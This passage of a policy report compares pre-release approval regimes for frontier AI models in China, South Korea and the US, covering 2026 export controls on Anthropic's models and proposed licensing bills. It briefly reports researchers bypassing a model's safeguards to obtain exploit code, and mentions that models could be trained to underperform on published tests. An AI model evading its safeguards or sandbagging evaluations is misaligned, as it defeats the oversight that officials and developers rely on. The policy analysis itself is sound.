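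None of these statements sets a date. Zhi argues for keeping narrow rules for now and writing a unified law once officials better understand the technology and its uses. Meanwhile, local governments are passing their own AI laws, which the state magazine Liaowang (2026) describes as finding a path for national safety rules. A life-cycle standard might matter more for frontier models than the general law, because it could cover training and internal use, which the filing system does not cover.

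### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, bases its safety duties on training compute instead of audience. They apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in California, and the implementing decree adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people. Heron is below the compute threshold and Heron 2 is above it.

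The developer of such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must report the results to the science ministry. Other parts of the Act apply regardless of compute. For instance, companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI, and they face extra duties for "high-impact" uses such as medical care and loan decisions.

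No official has to approve a release. If Heron 2's developer submits its results and gets no reply, it can launch on 1 March. In China, a developer that got no reply could not open a chatbot to the public.

The ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it. A company that neglects the safety duties can be fined only if it disobeys such an order. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a fiftieth of California's maximum. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so none is likely before late January 2027. Because the fine is tiny for a company able to train a model with 10^26 operations, the main sanction is the order to stop, which comes after the violation.

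### An international comparison

Qiao and colleagues compared how well 24 countries, including China and South Korea, had prepared for the risks of frontier AI by the end of August 2026. They used 22 indicators and gave each country a tier from S, the highest, to D on every one, without adding the results up into a ranking. The indicator closest to the subject of release permission is called "risk mitigation, permission constraints, and deployment control capacity". Its tiers depend on these facts:

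| Tier | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | Approval, licensing or filing before deployment; compulsory risk reduction; published access controls; arrangements for stopping or withdrawing a system; and a case since 2024 in which an authority suspended, withdrew or restricted one |
| A | Approval, licensing or filing, with stopping arrangements and an actual case; or compulsory risk reduction, with stopping arrangements, an actual case and published records of testing or risk reduction before deployment |
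| B | Either approval, licensing or filing, or compulsory risk reduction, plus published access controls, published records or an actual case |
| C | Any one of the first four items listed for Tier S |
| D | None of those four |

About a fifth of the countries reached S or A, compared with about two thirds on the indicator for setting and updating standards. Governments have evidently found it easier to write standards than to control deployment.

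The criteria are less useful for comparing release rules because they count approval, licensing and filing as the same thing. A country where officials only store the file scores as well on that point as one where they can refuse it. The criteria also do not cover which risks the authority examines, so China's filing system gets full credit on this point although it mostly tests content.

A country can also reach Tier A without any control over releases. South Korea has compulsory risk reduction and stop orders. Decisions by data protection authorities count as the actual case that Tier A requires, and in February 2025 South Korea's authority had DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its app over privacy. If South Korean companies have also published suitable test records, the country meets the conditions for Tier A, mainly because of a dispute about personal data.

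## Government clearance of releases in the United States

No American statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Yet in June 2026 a federal order led Anthropic to take two models offline for 18 days, and OpenAI delayed the general release of one of its own models until officials agreed to it. OpenAI's delay is an example of clearance, which is government consent that a developer waits for even though no statute requires a licence. Anthropic did face a licence requirement, but under a law written for exports.

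### Mythos and the order of 2 June

In April, Anthropic chose to give Mythos only to selected customers. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) traces the later federal order to the announcement of that decision. In May, according to Tom's Hardware, President Trump abandoned a draft that asked for 90 days of early access to new models. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which asks for at most 30 days.

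The order gave several agencies until 1 August to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer may ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government early access, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model before others. Partners that run hospitals, banks or power grids can use the head start to fix their software before criminals get the same tool.

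The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. If the developer of Heron 2 plans to release the model to partners on 1 February and to the public on 1 March, government access could begin on 2 January, about two months before the public launch. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage can last.

The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping people make pathogens would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that major developers might decline to take part, and that the review might be too short to find the risks.

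The order's section on frontier models ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause limits only what agencies can do under that section. It does not affect their powers under other laws, which the Commerce Department used ten days later. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer would have little basis to sue an agency for ignoring the clause.

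A developer that refuses to hand over its model can still have it designated as covered. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), objects that the NSA decides this using a benchmark that companies can't "see or contest". Officials share the results only "as appropriate", so a company that doesn't participate may never learn that its model is covered. The designation has no legal consequences under the order, but officials could use it to decide which companies to pressure.

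### The licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), US officials, Britain's AISI and private testers had helped to attack Fable's safeguards in tests before the launch.

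Late on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company needed an "individually-validated license" to send either model abroad or release it to any "foreign person" anywhere (News Times, 2026). This included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

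Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence for a specific activity. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains. The department had never used one to bar every foreigner in the world from a product.

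The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models would reach such users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic replied that the letter contained no specifics and that the company had received only verbal evidence.

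That evidence came from the Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and two other less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models Anthropic tried on the exploit could produce the same demonstration.

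Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The best argument for the government is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so safeguards that let through a harmless request might later let through a dangerous one. It is hard to tell whether officials reasoned this way. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He said that CAISI, also part of the department, makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

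The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June it allowed listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests.

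In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. He also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Clearance continued for Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended, as Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government before giving its other Glasswing partners access to the model.

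### How export controls reach people inside the country

Export rules can apply to disclosures made inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. American citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

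Suppose Commerce has put Heron 2 under export controls, and an engineer from Brazil works for its developer in Texas on a temporary visa. If a colleague gives her a copy of the weights, the company has probably exported them to Brazil, though neither she nor the file has left Texas.

The letter of 12 June went further by also treating use of a model as an export. A Canadian student in Texas who asks Heron 2 a question through the app sees the answer but not the weights. Harvard Law Review's essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as releasing the technology. The export-control bureau's own 2016 rule does not count merely potential access as a release. The regulations on deemed exports also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

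Mayer Brown adds that the bureau concluded in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate such access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

The Commerce Department could reply that access to a model is nearly as good as a copy of it, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on the outputs, a technique called distillation. This is a serious argument for controlling a laboratory that sends millions of prompts, but a poor one for cutting off the student.

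Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing, among other things, that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. The department's legal theory would then remain untested, and the department could use it again.

Export regulations also exempt software that is already widely available, and this exemption would probably cover a model once its developer has published the weights. The power therefore works best against companies that keep their models on their own servers, where models are already easiest to recall.

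### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. After OpenAI showed the government the model's capabilities, the government asked the company to start with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI agreed and told officials who the partners were. Altman called the change "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes all of these statements.

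OpenAI described a request rather than an order and cited no law requiring it to wait, so it could probably have refused. But two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had shown that it could take a competitor's model off the market within hours.

| Subject | What the government ordered or asked | Authority | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered frontier models | Early access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Executive Order 14409, voluntary | Since June 2026 | Still in force |
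| Fable 5 | A licence for exports and for access by any foreign person | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | 12 to 30 June | Anthropic's new filter and commitments |
| Mythos 5 | The same | The same | 12 to 30 June, eased on 26 June for listed organisations | The same |
| GPT-5.6 | A first release to a few partners known to the government | None cited | 26 June to about 8 July | The administration agreed to a broad launch |

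### Releases in the autumn

In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework required by the June order but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. Outsiders therefore can't tell what a developer agrees to by taking part, or what officials may ask for at the end of the 30 days.

OpenAI took part with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. Both releases apparently went ahead without an export-control order.

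The dates of SecureBio's private test of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that federal reviewers could spend much of their time testing versions that later change. SecureBio received near-final versions on 6 November. If federal testers had begun on 18 October, 30 days before the launch, they would have spent the first 19 days on earlier versions. They would then have needed to recheck any approval based on that work in the remaining 11 days.

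### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. A White House statement in December lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

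The accord had no dates at first. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, and later agreed these deadlines with the companies, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor, and announces a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
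- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for auditors to finish. If Heron 2's developer had signed, it could hire an auditor on 31 December and launch on 1 March without an audit report. The developer would also write the minimum standards itself. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

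The accord could still improve safety inside the companies, because an auditor who sees a company's internal controls may find problems that a 30-day test of hacking ability would miss. But the accord does not require an auditor or official to approve any release, so it neither replaces nor limits the clearance practised in the summer.

### A voluntary system or a licence

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has built "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime", in which officials now determine the standards that powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. Reddy (2026), in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, argues that companies have reason to participate because they must engage with the government to learn whether the classified benchmark covers their model, and because a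 say in choosing the trusted partners is a commercial advantage. A developer could decline and bet that the government will not escalate, but Reddy thinks this unlikely after the events of June.

The administration says developers choose whether to take part. The executive order says it does not require licensing, and Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" in September. On this view, the June letter to Anthropic was a separate response to a security risk, under a law Congress had passed years earlier.

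Two officials undermined the account of the programme as voluntary. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick's post on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, went further in July, when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. According to S&P Global, he replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose developer bypasses the process in the order.

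However, Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before the launch, so the think tank overstates its point when it describes the administration as punishing companies for not complying with its requests. Anthropic's case suggests that developers can't avoid an order by cooperating, which may be worse for them than being punished only for refusing.

A licence would still differ in one important way, because a developer could not release a model until the licensing authority approved it. Under the American arrangement, a developer is legally free to launch without approval unless it has received a letter. In the summer of 2026, this freedom was of little use to a leading developer with a model that was very good at hacking. A developer whose model poses no unusual cyber risk can probably still rely on it.

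### How officials decide

On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it decides. Their letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), contains nine questions for six senior officials and requests an answer within 30 days. The senators accept that the security concerns may have been real. They ask about the standards, the legal authority and how a company can object, and warn that unpredictable restrictions could drive customers to Chinese models. It is unclear whether the administration replied.

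Secrecy about the criteria is partly reasonable. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to do badly on them, and foreign intelligence services would learn what the NSA is worried about. But the government could publish the procedure and describe in general terms what makes a model too dangerous to release. Lutnick's letter of 30 June also didn't define what would justify a new restriction, so Anthropic can't know which future flaw would lead to its models being taken offline again.

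The government has also given few reasons. The public learned about the letter of 12 June from Anthropic and from copies that reporters obtained. The senators also asked about changes to models that officials request informally while an export control is possible, and about how officials record those requests. Anthropic developed its new filter in close cooperation with the government, and without a written record, outsiders cannot tell whether officials asked for that filter or for anything unrelated to security.

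The order limits early access to 30 days but sets no deadline for a decision, because officially the government has no decision to make. Anthropic waited 18 days and OpenAI about 12. These waits were not long, but neither company knew in advance when its wait would end. Chinese companies waiting for a filing number face much the same uncertainty.

An is-informed letter does not need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary export licence applications. Kessler confirmed that they did not review the June letter. There is also no formal appeal. A company can apply for a licence, negotiate or go to court, but a lawsuit takes far longer than 18 days, and a developer that depends on the government's goodwill for its next release has good reason not to sue.

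The record looks worst on equal treatment. Only Anthropic received an order, although according to its own tests several competitors' models could do what had alarmed the government. Just Security notes speculation that officials targeted the company, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. A more innocent explanation for why OpenAI received only a request is that GPT-5.6 was not yet public, while Fable 5 was already in use and had a reported flaw. The government has not published its criteria or reasons, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

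## How a licence for frontier models would work

On 3 December 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would make approval a legal condition of releasing an advanced AI model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration's unpublished framework leaves it unclear which models are covered and whether developers may share a model with foreign governments. A licensing law would have to settle such questions in advance. Regulators of aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors have done so for decades, though some of their answers suit AI much better than others.

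### Which activity needs permission

The US Federal Aviation Administration issues separate certificates for an aircraft's design, the factory that builds it and each finished aircraft. A licence for a model would mostly resemble the design approval, called a type certificate. Copies of a model are identical, so once officials have examined one, they would learn nothing from inspecting the others.

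The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a new drug before it is tested on people and again before it is sold. A company sends the FDA its testing plan and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects, but it needs full approval to sell the drug. Nuclear plants traditionally needed a construction permit and then an operating licence, though a newer procedure combines the two.

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a similar pair of gates for the largest AI projects, one before large-scale training and one before deployment, with monitoring afterwards. At the first gate, the developer of Heron 2 could show officials only its security, its plans and a forecast of the model's capabilities, because the model itself would not be ready to show until the second gate.

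The company uses Heron 2 internally during the six months between those gates. Nuclear law has no such gap, because an operator can't run a reactor without a licence, even if it isn't selling the electricity yet. The SAFE AI Act would close the gap by requiring tests before internal as well as external deployment. In September, a coalition asked the Senate for the same requirement in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The rule would need an exception for experiments in a sealed environment, since a developer has to run a model to find out what is wrong with it.

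### The application and the standard of safety

An aircraft maker and the FAA first agree on which rules the design must meet. If the design has a feature that the rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. This would be useful for AI, where new abilities appear in almost every generation. But the FAA adds its special conditions to a large body of existing requirements, while nearly all the requirements for frontier models would have to be special conditions.

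A licence application for Heron 2 could reuse most of the Model Report that the EU's Code of Practice requires, so the paperwork would be easy compared with deciding how safe the model has to be.

FAA guidance allows a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur about once in a billion flight hours. Suppose Congress allowed Heron 2 one catastrophe in a billion conversations. At 100 million conversations a week, that would permit about five catastrophes a year. Limiting them to one a century would require a rate below one in 500 billion conversations, and testers would need about 1.5 trillion trials without a failure to demonstrate that rate with 95 percent confidence.

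Engineers estimate how often an airliner will fail by measuring the failure rates of its components and combining them, rather than by flying it for billions of hours before approval. Two independent systems that each fail once in 32,000 hours will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The method depends on independence, which AI safeguards mostly lack. If Heron 2's refusals let through one dangerous request in 1,000 and its filter misses one in 1,000, together they would miss one in a million if they failed independently. But wording that gets past the model may well get past the filter too. If the filter misses half of the requests that get past the refusals, the combined rate is one in 2,000, which is 500 times worse.

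Medicines law instead weighs benefits against risks, as the FRONTIER Act does for its private verifiers. This works tolerably for a drug because the FDA approves it for a stated use and trials measure its effects and side effects in the same patients. It is harder to apply to Heron 2, which has no stated use. Nuclear law requires "adequate protection" of the public, a phrase so broad that the regulator has had to write detailed technical rules to define it.

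*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) borrows a different part of nuclear practice. Government scientists, the national laboratories and the security agencies would define hazard levels for AI within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and would publish the safeguards each level requires. The levels would be based on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. An inspector can check for a required safeguard far more easily than she can check a probability. But someone still has to assign each AI model to a level and know that the safeguards for that level are enough. The science needed to set levels and safeguards for loss of control hardly exists, so six months looks very optimistic.

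### Burden of proof and missed deadlines

In all three industries, the applicant must prove that it meets the standard. Representative Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, seems to want the same for AI. She says in a press release from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework".

The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose the standard is that Heron 2 must succeed in fewer than 1 percent of attempts to break into a hardened network, and it has failed all 12 of its attempts. As calculated earlier, proving such a low rate takes about 300 failures in a row. If officials must prove that the model is dangerous, they can't do so with these results, and Heron 2 goes on sale. If the developer must prove that it is safe, Heron 2 has to wait for more tests.

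An agency's delay can also determine whether an applicant may proceed. The FDA aims to rule on an ordinary application for a new kind of drug within ten months of accepting the file, or six months for a priority drug. If it is late, the drug stays off the market. But a company that submits a plan for a first trial in people may begin after 30 days if the FDA has not responded.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would apply the second rule to release itself since, as Khan points out, the developer could launch if CAISI missed its deadline. Treating silence as consent is reasonable for a trial in which doctors monitor a few dozen volunteers and the FDA can still halt it later. It is harder to defend for a product that millions of people will use on the first day.

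If a regulator's silence counts as a refusal, officials under pressure may approve a model just to meet the deadline. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before an FDA deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, though the FDA disputed some of their data. A compromise for AI would be to let the developer serve a limited group of vetted customers once the deadline passes, while the public release waits. The developer would earn some money during the delay, and officials would not have to choose between rushing an approval and blocking the model completely.

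### Conditions and changes after approval

A regulator sometimes needs to attach conditions to an approval, because approving a product outright and refusing it can both be bad options. The FDA, for example, allows thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, on the American market only through a programme that includes certified pharmacies and pregnancy tests. For Heron 2, the conditions might be identity checks for anyone who wants its full cybersecurity functions, or a ban on publishing the weights.

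Models change much more often than drugs or aircraft, so a licence that covered only the exact version tested would be out of date within weeks. Drug makers need FDA approval before a major change in how they manufacture a drug, must notify the agency of a moderate change, usually 30 days ahead, and report small changes once a year. Nuclear operators may change a plant without permission if their own analysis finds no more than a minimal increase in risk, and inspectors can check the analysis later.

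Heron 2's developer could similarly use an annual report to disclose a faster version with identical answers, and give notice before adding a language. It would need a new approval before letting the model run for days without supervision. The July text of the FRONTIER Act usefully defines a substantial modification by how a developer deploys the model. Its examples are releasing the weights, allowing a new kind of fine-tuning and adding a feature (U.S. House of Representatives). None of these requires much additional training compute, so the EU's one-third rule would not cover any of them.

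The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong with a light procedure for changes. Boeing had the plane approved as an amended version of a 1960s design. Its new software could push the nose down based on a single sensor. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, and its own officials did not fully understand what the software could do. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A developer seeking approval for the fifth update to an approved model will have the same incentive to describe the change as small.

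Congress would also have to decide whether a licence protects its holder from lawsuits. American law has precedents for both. Federal approval blocks many state-law claims over high-risk medical devices, but makers of approved brand-name drugs can still be sued over inadequate warnings. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* warns of a gap in military work, where protections written for makers of traditional weapons can shield AI companies from liability for risks they should have foreseen. If licensed developers remained liable, they would have a reason to report what the examiners missed.

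### Revocation and appeal

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most federal agencies, normally requires written notice and a chance to correct the problem before an agency revokes a licence. It makes exceptions for wilful violations and for threats to public health or safety. A licence for frontier models would probably also need a separate power of suspension. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after its second crash and kept it grounded for 20 months without revoking its type certificate. Suspension is easier for officials to use because it is reversible and doesn't require them to settle the whole case first.

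A refused applicant can usually go to court, but it is much harder for outsiders who think an agency approved something dangerous to do so. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the FDA's rules on the abortion drug mifepristone because the doctors who brought it had suffered no injury of their own. Nuclear law, by contrast, lets people whose interests a plant may affect, such as its neighbours, ask for a hearing.

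The people at risk from a frontier model could be anywhere, so it has no neighbours in this sense. Under the usual rules, Heron 2's developer could sue over a refusal, while hardly anyone could sue over an approval. An agency that faces lawsuits from only one side will tend to give that side what it wants. Congress could allow state attorneys general to challenge approvals, although courts would still require them to show an injury to their state. Publishing the reasons for each approval would be an easier remedy and would at least give critics something to examine.

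### The American proposals compared

None of the proposals in the table below was law in early December 2026. Besides the bills already mentioned, it includes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, and a draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers.

| Proposal | What must happen before release | Who examines the model | Standard | Power to stop a release |
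|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Government approval | Independent verification organisations | Evaluation regime set up by a new Commerce Department regulator | Yes; without approval there is no release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Tests, also before internal use | Government evaluators inside the company | Binding, set by the government | Yes, if the commerce secretary finds the danger unacceptable |
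| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No approval | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal standard | Yes, for dangerous models |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Participation in a federal testing programme | Energy Department | No pass mark | Only against developers that don't take part |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI evaluation, unless it misses the deadline | CAISI | No pass mark that blocks release | No |
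| Anthropic's draft | No approval | Not a government licensing authority | Catastrophe test of 50 casualties or $1 billion | Arguably less than under current law |

Only the MONITOR Act would create a licence in the full sense. The SAFE AI Act comes close, because a model must meet the government's standards and officials can block it. But the secretary has to act to stop a release, so one could go ahead if the secretary was busy or reluctant. The SAFE AI Act is stricter in other respects. Its evaluators would work inside the company, as federal inspectors do at nuclear plants and large banks, and would see a model months before anyone applied to sell it.

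Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. But his bill relies on private verifiers for evaluations, so the quality of a licence would depend on firms that the applicants hire.

The licence in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would depend on a developer's participation, not on its model's safety. A developer that hands over what the Energy Department asks for could release a model that did badly in testing, while one that refuses would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill is partly meant to collect evidence, and it directs the department to propose a permanent system to Congress. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for less. He wanted developers to disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release,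 according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Politico published a leaked copy of Anthropic's own draft bill on 16 October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. No statute currently requires a licence, but in June the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models off the market with a letter, and a law that spelled out narrower powers could make that more difficult. Hashim wants strict regulation, but a reader more worried about officials acting arbitrarily might consider narrower powers an improvement.

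Other proposals are less like a licence. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on developers and override state AI laws, whereas the three bills at the top of the table would leave stronger state laws in place. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for emergency shutdowns but doesn't require developers to get permission before launching a model. At the other extreme, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A ban is simpler than a licence because it involves no approvals, but officials would still have to decide which models count as superintelligent.

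All these bills will lapse if they have not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, so Schiff will almost certainly have to introduce his again. Party support is also uncertain. The original FRONTIER Act had Republican and Democratic sponsors (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), but Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three current bills with a Republican backer, and its sponsors were still asking experts for comments in November. If developers continue to release a major model every three months, each would release about six during the bill's 18-month delay.

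### Heron 2 under the MONITOR Act

In the following story, private verifiers evaluate the model, and releasing it without approval is unlawful. Both features come from the bill as Hashim and colleagues describe it. The dates, conditions and review period are invented to show how the parts would fit together.

Heron 2 finishes training on 1 September, and the developer wants to launch on 1 March. The bill requires approval only for release, so the company can start using the model internally straight away. In October it hires a licensed verifier and gives it two versions of the model, one with safeguards and one without. By the end of November the verifier has found the model's flaw in Portuguese, this time in its answers about biological weapons.

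The company retrains the model and adds a filter. The verifier repeats the tests in 20 languages, finds no further dangerous answers and writes its report. On 4 January the company applies to the new regulator in the Commerce Department. Officials take two weeks to check that the file is complete, and a 45-day review then starts on 18 January. The decision is due on 4 March, three days after the planned launch.

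In February an official notices that the verifier tested each language separately, and she asks what happens when a user mixes Portuguese and Spanish in one question. The review pauses for ten days while the company runs the tests, which moves the deadline to 14 March. The tests show that the mixed questions are harmless. On 14 March the regulator approves Heron 2 for access through the developer's own servers, on condition that only vetted customers can use its full hacking abilities. Publishing the weights would require a separate application.

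The company launches 13 days late. It could have avoided most of the delay by applying in December, but it was still repairing the model then. If the mixed questions had revealed another flaw, the regulator would have refused the licence and explained why in writing, and the company could have corrected the model and applied again. It could also have sued, but Heron 2 would probably have been outdated by the time a court ruled.

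Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would have been on site when training ended. They might have found the Portuguese flaw before the company's biologists and engineers spent the autumn working with the model. Under the revised FRONTIER Act, the company could have launched on 1 March without waiting for an answer, unless the government used its power to block the model.

### Is a licence a restraint on speech?

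In one respect, the First Amendment makes licensing harder for frontier models in the United States than for aviation or medicine. Courts presume that a prior restraint, an official order that stops speech before it happens, is invalid. If releasing a model is speech, requiring a licence to release it looks like a prior restraint.

In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a mathematician won a free-speech challenge to export rules that required a licence to publish the source code of his encryption program. A federal appeals panel held that the rules were a prior restraint with too few safeguards. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules, so the decision is not binding precedent. Another appeals court agreed in 2000 that source code is protected expression. In 2001 a third upheld a ban on distributing code that unlocked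 copy-protected DVDs, reasoning that the law targeted what the code did rather than what it expressed.

Supporters of a licence can build on the DVD case. Officials would ask whether Heron 2 can break into a network, much as they ask whether an aircraft can stay in the air. No person wrote the weights, and nobody can read ideas in them the way a programmer reads source code. Courts are also unsure whether a model's output is speech. In a 2025 case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage, to hold that the chatbot's words were speech.

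Opponents would answer that people use models mainly to receive text, and that the Constitution protects readers as well as writers. Testing whether Heron 2 explains how to make a pathogen means judging the content of its answers, and rules based on content normally face the strictest constitutional review. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. A licence requirement would be broader than an order against one article, because the licence would have to be granted before anyone had asked the model a harmful question.

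The outcome probably depends on what the licence covers. A requirement limited to hosted services, and to severe abilities such as hacking or weapons design, has a good chance of being upheld. The government's interest is very strong, and the company remains free to say whatever it likes about its research. The case for requiring a licence is weaker when a university group wants to publish weights for others to study, because that looks much more like *Bernstein*. A licence that depended on whether a model could manipulate voters would be the most likely to be struck down, because officials would be judging political persuasion. The EU's Code requires signatories to assess manipulation, but Congress could not safely make that a condition of release.

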